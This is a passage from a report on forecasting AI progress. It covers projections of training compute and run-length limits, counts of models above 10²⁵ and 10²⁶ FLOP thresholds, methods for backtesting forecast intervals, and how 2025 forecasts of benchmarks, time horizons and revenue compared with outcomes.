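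The interval includes uncertainty in the trend line and in the rates of progress that set the limit, but not the scatter of individual runs, so one unusually long run could reach the limit well before the trend does. The calculation assumes that progress in chips and algorithms stays at its historical rate and that growing budgets do not shorten the best length for a run.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead fixes the limit in advance. It compares the training compute of frontier models, which grows 4.8-fold a year, with the compute that the same hardware could supply in a one-year run, which grows 3.2-fold a year. The trends meet in March 2029. If developers accept three-year runs, the trends meet in 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2039.

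The long late tail comes from dividing by the difference between two slopes. The gap closes at 0.68 − 0.51 ≈ 0.18 OOM a year, and an error in either slope changes this small number. If the two slope errors were independent, Epoch AI's intervals would imply about a 3% chance that the gap is not closing. Because the two trends share many models, some of the error probably cancels. A limit three times as long adds 0.48 OOM to the distance, which takes 2.7 years to cover at the central rate but much longer if the gap is closing slowly.

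Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the one-year limit is 2026 to 2036 in its overview but February 2028 to November 2030 in its account of the analysis. The wider interval is easier to reconcile with an 80% interval that reaches 2039 for three-year runs. The intervals come from resampling the models, so they include uncertainty in both lines. They leave out noise around the lines and the possibility that the length of training runs will level off gradually rather than abruptly. After the limit, training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year unless developers added hardware faster, and three years later it would be about 30% of the level on the old trend.

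### Counting models above a compute threshold

Some policies depend on how many models will exceed a threshold by a given date. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of such models in four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the median case.
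2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Set the size of each year's largest model by drawing its share of all training compute, between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the rest among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and count those above the threshold.

The table gives the median and 90% interval from 1,000 simulations.

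| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The simulations vary the growth of total compute, the largest model's share and the division among model sizes, so the interval includes uncertainty about these parameters. It does not include uncertainty about the split between training and other uses, or account for models missing from the data. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so they think their medians are probably too low.

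Their alternative calculations show that these fixed choices matter a lot. All figures are for models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Faster growth in total compute | 195 | 115 to 363 |
| 70% to 90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 132 to 380 |
| Much more compute goes to smaller models | 359 | 205 to 637 |

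The median in the last row lies outside the baseline interval. Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020–2023, and all 24 actual counts fell inside the 90% intervals. This result only weakly supports the forecast because they chose the parameter ranges using data from the same years.

In its own projection of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI instead published separate conservative and aggressive growth scenarios, each with an 80% interval for uncertainty in chip prices, training time and the spread of compute across models. Readers can therefore see how much of the range depends on the scenario.

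A threshold that moves with the frontier removes most of the uncertainty about growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% interval widens only from 7–25 to 7–35.

Their forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP also implies a date for any count. Interpolating between the year-end figures puts the hundredth model in about July 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2026 to November 2028. This conversion needs no first-passage correction, because a cumulative count that has reached 100 never falls back below it.

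## How past forecasts and their intervals have performed

Kumar and Manning tested their method on years whose data they had also used to fit its parameters. A stricter test of an interval uses only outcomes that were not used to build it. Statisticians have run such tests for decades and have mostly found that the intervals were too narrow. Several forecasts of AI progress are now old enough for a first comparison with actual outcomes.

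### Testing an interval on later data

The test puts the forecaster back at an earlier date:

1. Choose a past date and set aside all later data.
2. Fit the model to the rest and calculate intervals for several lead times.
3. Record whether each outcome falls inside its interval, and by how much the forecast missed.
4. Move the date forward by one observation and repeat.
5. Count the results separately for each lead time.

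Chatfield describes an early example of building forecast intervals directly from past errors. Williams and Goodman did this in 1971 for the number of business telephone lines in service, because the forecast errors did not follow a normal distribution.

Step 2 has to repeat every choice the forecaster would have made, including the window and the shape of the curve. Picking the shape using the whole record uses the outcomes that the forecast is supposed to predict.

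About 95% of outcomes should fall inside the 95% intervals at every lead time. Errors should also grow with lead time as the model predicts. To check this, the forecaster divides each error by the standard deviation predicted for its lead time, as Farmer and Lafond did for 53 technologies. If the noise is known, the squares of these ratios should average close to 1 at both short and long lead times.

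A test on a small number of forecasts can fail to detect intervals that are much too narrow. If 95% intervals are correct, 20 independent forecasts produce one miss on average, and four or more misses only 1.6% of the time. If the intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, four or more misses occur 59% of the time, so a test that requires four misses would fail to detect the problem about 41% of the time.

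Counting misses also rewards intervals that are uselessly wide. The interval score, which the M4 forecasting competition popularised, penalises both width and misses. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) gives the formula, which for an interval from l to u and an outcome y is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance by which y falls outside)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score. Lower scores are better. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, intervals of the right width score 4.7 on average, intervals twice as wide score 7.8, and intervals half as wide score 8.9.

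### Diagnosing the cause of misses

Different faults leave different patterns of error:

| Cause | Side of the misses | Effect of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Noise estimate too low | Both | Misses equally common at every lead time |
| Slope uncertainty left out | Both, across many series | Misses more common at long lead times |
| Wrong starting level | One | Error stays the same |
| Wrong slope | One | Error grows in proportion to lead time |
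| Break after the forecast date | One | Error starts to grow at the break |
| Curved trend | One | Error grows with the square of lead time |

Short lead times are best for checking the noise estimate, because an error in the slope has had little time to move the forecast. If the estimated noise is half the true noise, 95% intervals contain about 67% of outcomes at any lead time.

The error in a single forecast is rarely enough to tell whether a wrong parameter or noise caused it. Suppose a forecaster uses METR's doubling time of 196 days when the true one is 131 days. The forecast slope is then too low by 0.28 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. If shocks are lasting and yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the resulting error is 0.9 standard deviations of the accumulated noise after one year and 1.6 after three, and noise alone could easily produce an error of either size.

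Making more forecasts from the same series adds less evidence about accuracy than the number of forecasts suggests. Two three-year forecasts that start a year apart share two years of shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.67 even if the slope is known. If forecasts start every month, the correlation between neighbouring ones is 0.97. A 12-year record that reserves its first six years for fitting allows 37 monthly three-year forecasts, but only two that do not overlap, and those two still rely on much of the same early data to estimate the slope.

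### Why fitted models look better than they forecast

Many intervals use the fitted model's residuals to estimate the size of the noise. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, compared residuals with errors on data not used to fit the model and found large differences. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* made a similar comparison on 1,001 series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share within the fitted data, but in actual forecasts it was much higher for most series, lead times and methods.

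One reason is that a forecaster who tries many models and keeps the best fit will tend to keep one that happens to match the noise. In an example Chatfield cites, neural networks fitted to airline data typically had one-step forecast errors about twice as large as their residuals. The ratio was higher for more complicated networks, which fitted the past data better but forecast less accurately.

Free Range Stats isolated this effect in an experiment on 10,000 simulated series of 100 observations each, with the last ten held out as the test. When the software was given the form of the model and had to estimate only its constants, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it also had to select the form from the data, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further at longer lead times. Real series should give worse results, because the process that generated the simulated data did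 not change between the fit and the test.

AI series are much shorter than 90 observations. The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals in repeated simulations of a random walk with drift, when the forecaster estimates the slope and noise from six yearly changes. The first two kinds of interval extend 1.96 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast, and the last uses the t distribution.

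| Lead time | Noise only | Noise and slope error | Noise, slope error and t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| 6 years | 78% | 89% | 95% |
| 12 years | 69% | 89% | 95% |

The last column is right only because the simulated series are random walks with a constant slope. Chatfield describes a case in which the choice of model mattered far more. David Draper compared ten econometric models of the oil price that used data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future within the selected model made up only about 20% of the total variance. Assuming normal errors, a 95% interval that counts only that part would contain about 62% of outcomes.

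### Training compute from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI checked whether its growth rates could reproduce the training compute of later models. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected growth of fourfold and fivefold a year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table adds projections from GPT-3 at the growth rates Epoch AI found using only earlier data. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

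| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (notable models before GPT-3) | 0.8 | 2 |
| 4-fold | 1 | 4 |
| 5-fold | 3 | 8 |
| 6.9-fold (frontier models before GPT-3) | 7 | 27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 | 5 |

The fourfold and fivefold rates come within about a factor of two of both models. However, Epoch AI chose those rates from data up to May 2024, which include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The rates describe the period well, but nobody could have made this forecast in 2020.

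A forecaster in 2020 would have estimated that training compute was growing 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models they counted. Projections of Gemini Ultra's training compute from these two rates differ by a factor of about 15. Epoch AI considers this wider projection reasonably consistent with the outcomes.

The confidence intervals for these early slopes, 2.7 to 3.8 for notable models and 5.9 to 8.0 for frontier models, would have misled the forecaster. Extending both ends of each interval to both release dates gives four ranges, and none contains the actual compute. The ranges for notable models are too low, and those for frontier models are too high. With lasting shocks, yearly noise of 0.3 OOM and ten years of data, a 95% prediction interval for Gemini Ultra would extend a factor of about 19 either way, which is wide enough to contain the outcome from either starting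 slope.

The errors of the frontier-rate forecast also follow the pattern of a wrong slope. The forecast is about three times too high for GPT-4 and more than five times too high for Gemini Ultra, which fits the slowdown that Epoch AI later found in the growth of frontier compute. But the two outcomes amount to little more than one test, because they share the first 2.8 of 3.5 years of growth. If shocks persist, their errors have a correlation of about 0.9.

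### Time horizons since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month time horizon in mid-2029. Working back from that date with their 207-day doubling time gives the time horizon their trend implied for each later model.

| Model | Level implied by the 2025 trend | METR's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | About 3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.6 |
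| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours | 4.6 |
| Leading models, November 2026 | 7 hours | About 40 hours | 6 |

All four errors are in the same direction, and they grow over time. OpenAI's o3 was already 1.9 times above the line in April 2025. The ratio roughly tripled in 19 months, whereas it would have stayed near 1.9 if o3's lead had been a lasting shock and the slope had been right. That growth corresponds to a slope error of about 0.3 OOM a year. Adding this to the paper's slope of 0.53 gives 0.84 OOM a year, or a doubling every 131 days, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023.

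Changes in measurement explain some of the gap. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which lowers its ratio to 1.6. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to ratios from 2 to 25.

Even so, the growth since o3 was not unusual compared with a full prediction interval. With lasting shocks, yearly noise of 0.3 OOM and a six-year record, a forecast from o3 would have had a standard deviation of 0.42 OOM after 19 months. The error was 0.49 OOM, or 1.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues had also warned that training models to act as agents and eventually automating AI research were more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it.

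On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). METR's March estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, already above Cotra's 20th percentile with nine months to go.

This forecast's interval has held up better than its median, although the forecast looked like a failure in the spring. The percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 OOM, close to the yearly noise in the running example. METR's November figure of about 40 hours falls at the 80th percentile. Growth at the latest rate would bring it to about 50 hours by the end of the year, near the 90th percentile, and an outcome that high should occur in about one in ten forecasts.

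Cotra's correction may prove less accurate than the original. In the March post, which first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the time horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. That is about twice what November's results suggest, although METR obtained those results on a newer set of tasks.

### Scores on forecasts from 2025

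Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also scored the forecasts that Todd had made for a panel called LEAP from August 2025:

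| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest outcome in Todd's review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Frontier AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

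Todd counts three forecasts inside their intervals and two misses, both for benchmark scores that rose much faster than forecast. Todd gives two explanations. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's estimates fell halfway between the old and new trends, which is an error in estimating the slope after a trend break. Second, Todd treated a percentage-point gain as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, when a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

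Forecasts of the best FrontierMath score depend heavily on the scale used to extrapolate. On an S-shaped curve, steady progress adds a constant amount each year to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The best score was 2% when a survey began at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later, a gain of 3.5 units. Another 3.5 units would raise it to 96% by the end of 2026, close to what happened, while adding the same number of percentage points again would raise it to only 79%. But o3 had raised the best score to 24% soon after the survey opened, and extrapolating the log-odds from that score gives only 60%. Using the right scale therefore removes one source of error, but the slope still depends on the choice of starting point.

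A scale with a ceiling can also hide forecast errors. Todd expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. That number may well prove accurate, even though models came within three points of it more than three years early. Scoring forecasts on when a series reaches a given level avoids this problem.

The survey itself had a more balanced record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports results for the survey's 421 participants, who mostly expected fast progress.

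| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for OSWorld. The SWE-bench Verified error is much smaller in percentage points, but the two errors are almost equal in log-odds.

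The revenue forecasts were too low because they started from too low a figure and underestimated growth. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a combined revenue of $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

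### How many tests these misses provide

If Todd's intervals were meant to contain 80% of outcomes, two or more misses in five independent forecasts would happen 26% of the time. For 90% intervals the figure is 8%. The forecasts were also far from independent. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics and programming together, and the same capabilities drove revenue. When n results have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

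n/[1 + (n − 1)·r]

With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent tests, and a hundred forecasts about the same period would be worth only two. Asking more people adds little because the same unexpected events affect all their forecasts. Cotra's forecast, METR's trend and the later data on which Epoch AI tested its eight curves all cover the same acceleration.

Scoring forecasts before their target dates also reveals more of those that predicted too little progress than those that predicted too much. A record score can pass a December forecast as early as April, but nobody can confirm a shortfall until December ends. Todd's revenue forecast may yet prove too high, but in October it could only be scored as a hit.

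A single surprising event is also weak evidence about a forecaster's intervals, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. The median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054. That gap is much harder to attribute to bad luck, but their answers also reflect views formed at one time.

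Open Philanthropy's 2023 study of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that older forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the recent error. Forecasters who already use the faster trend since 2023 should therefore be wary of also correcting for past underestimates, because that would count the same acceleration twice unless there is separate evidence that the pace will increase again.
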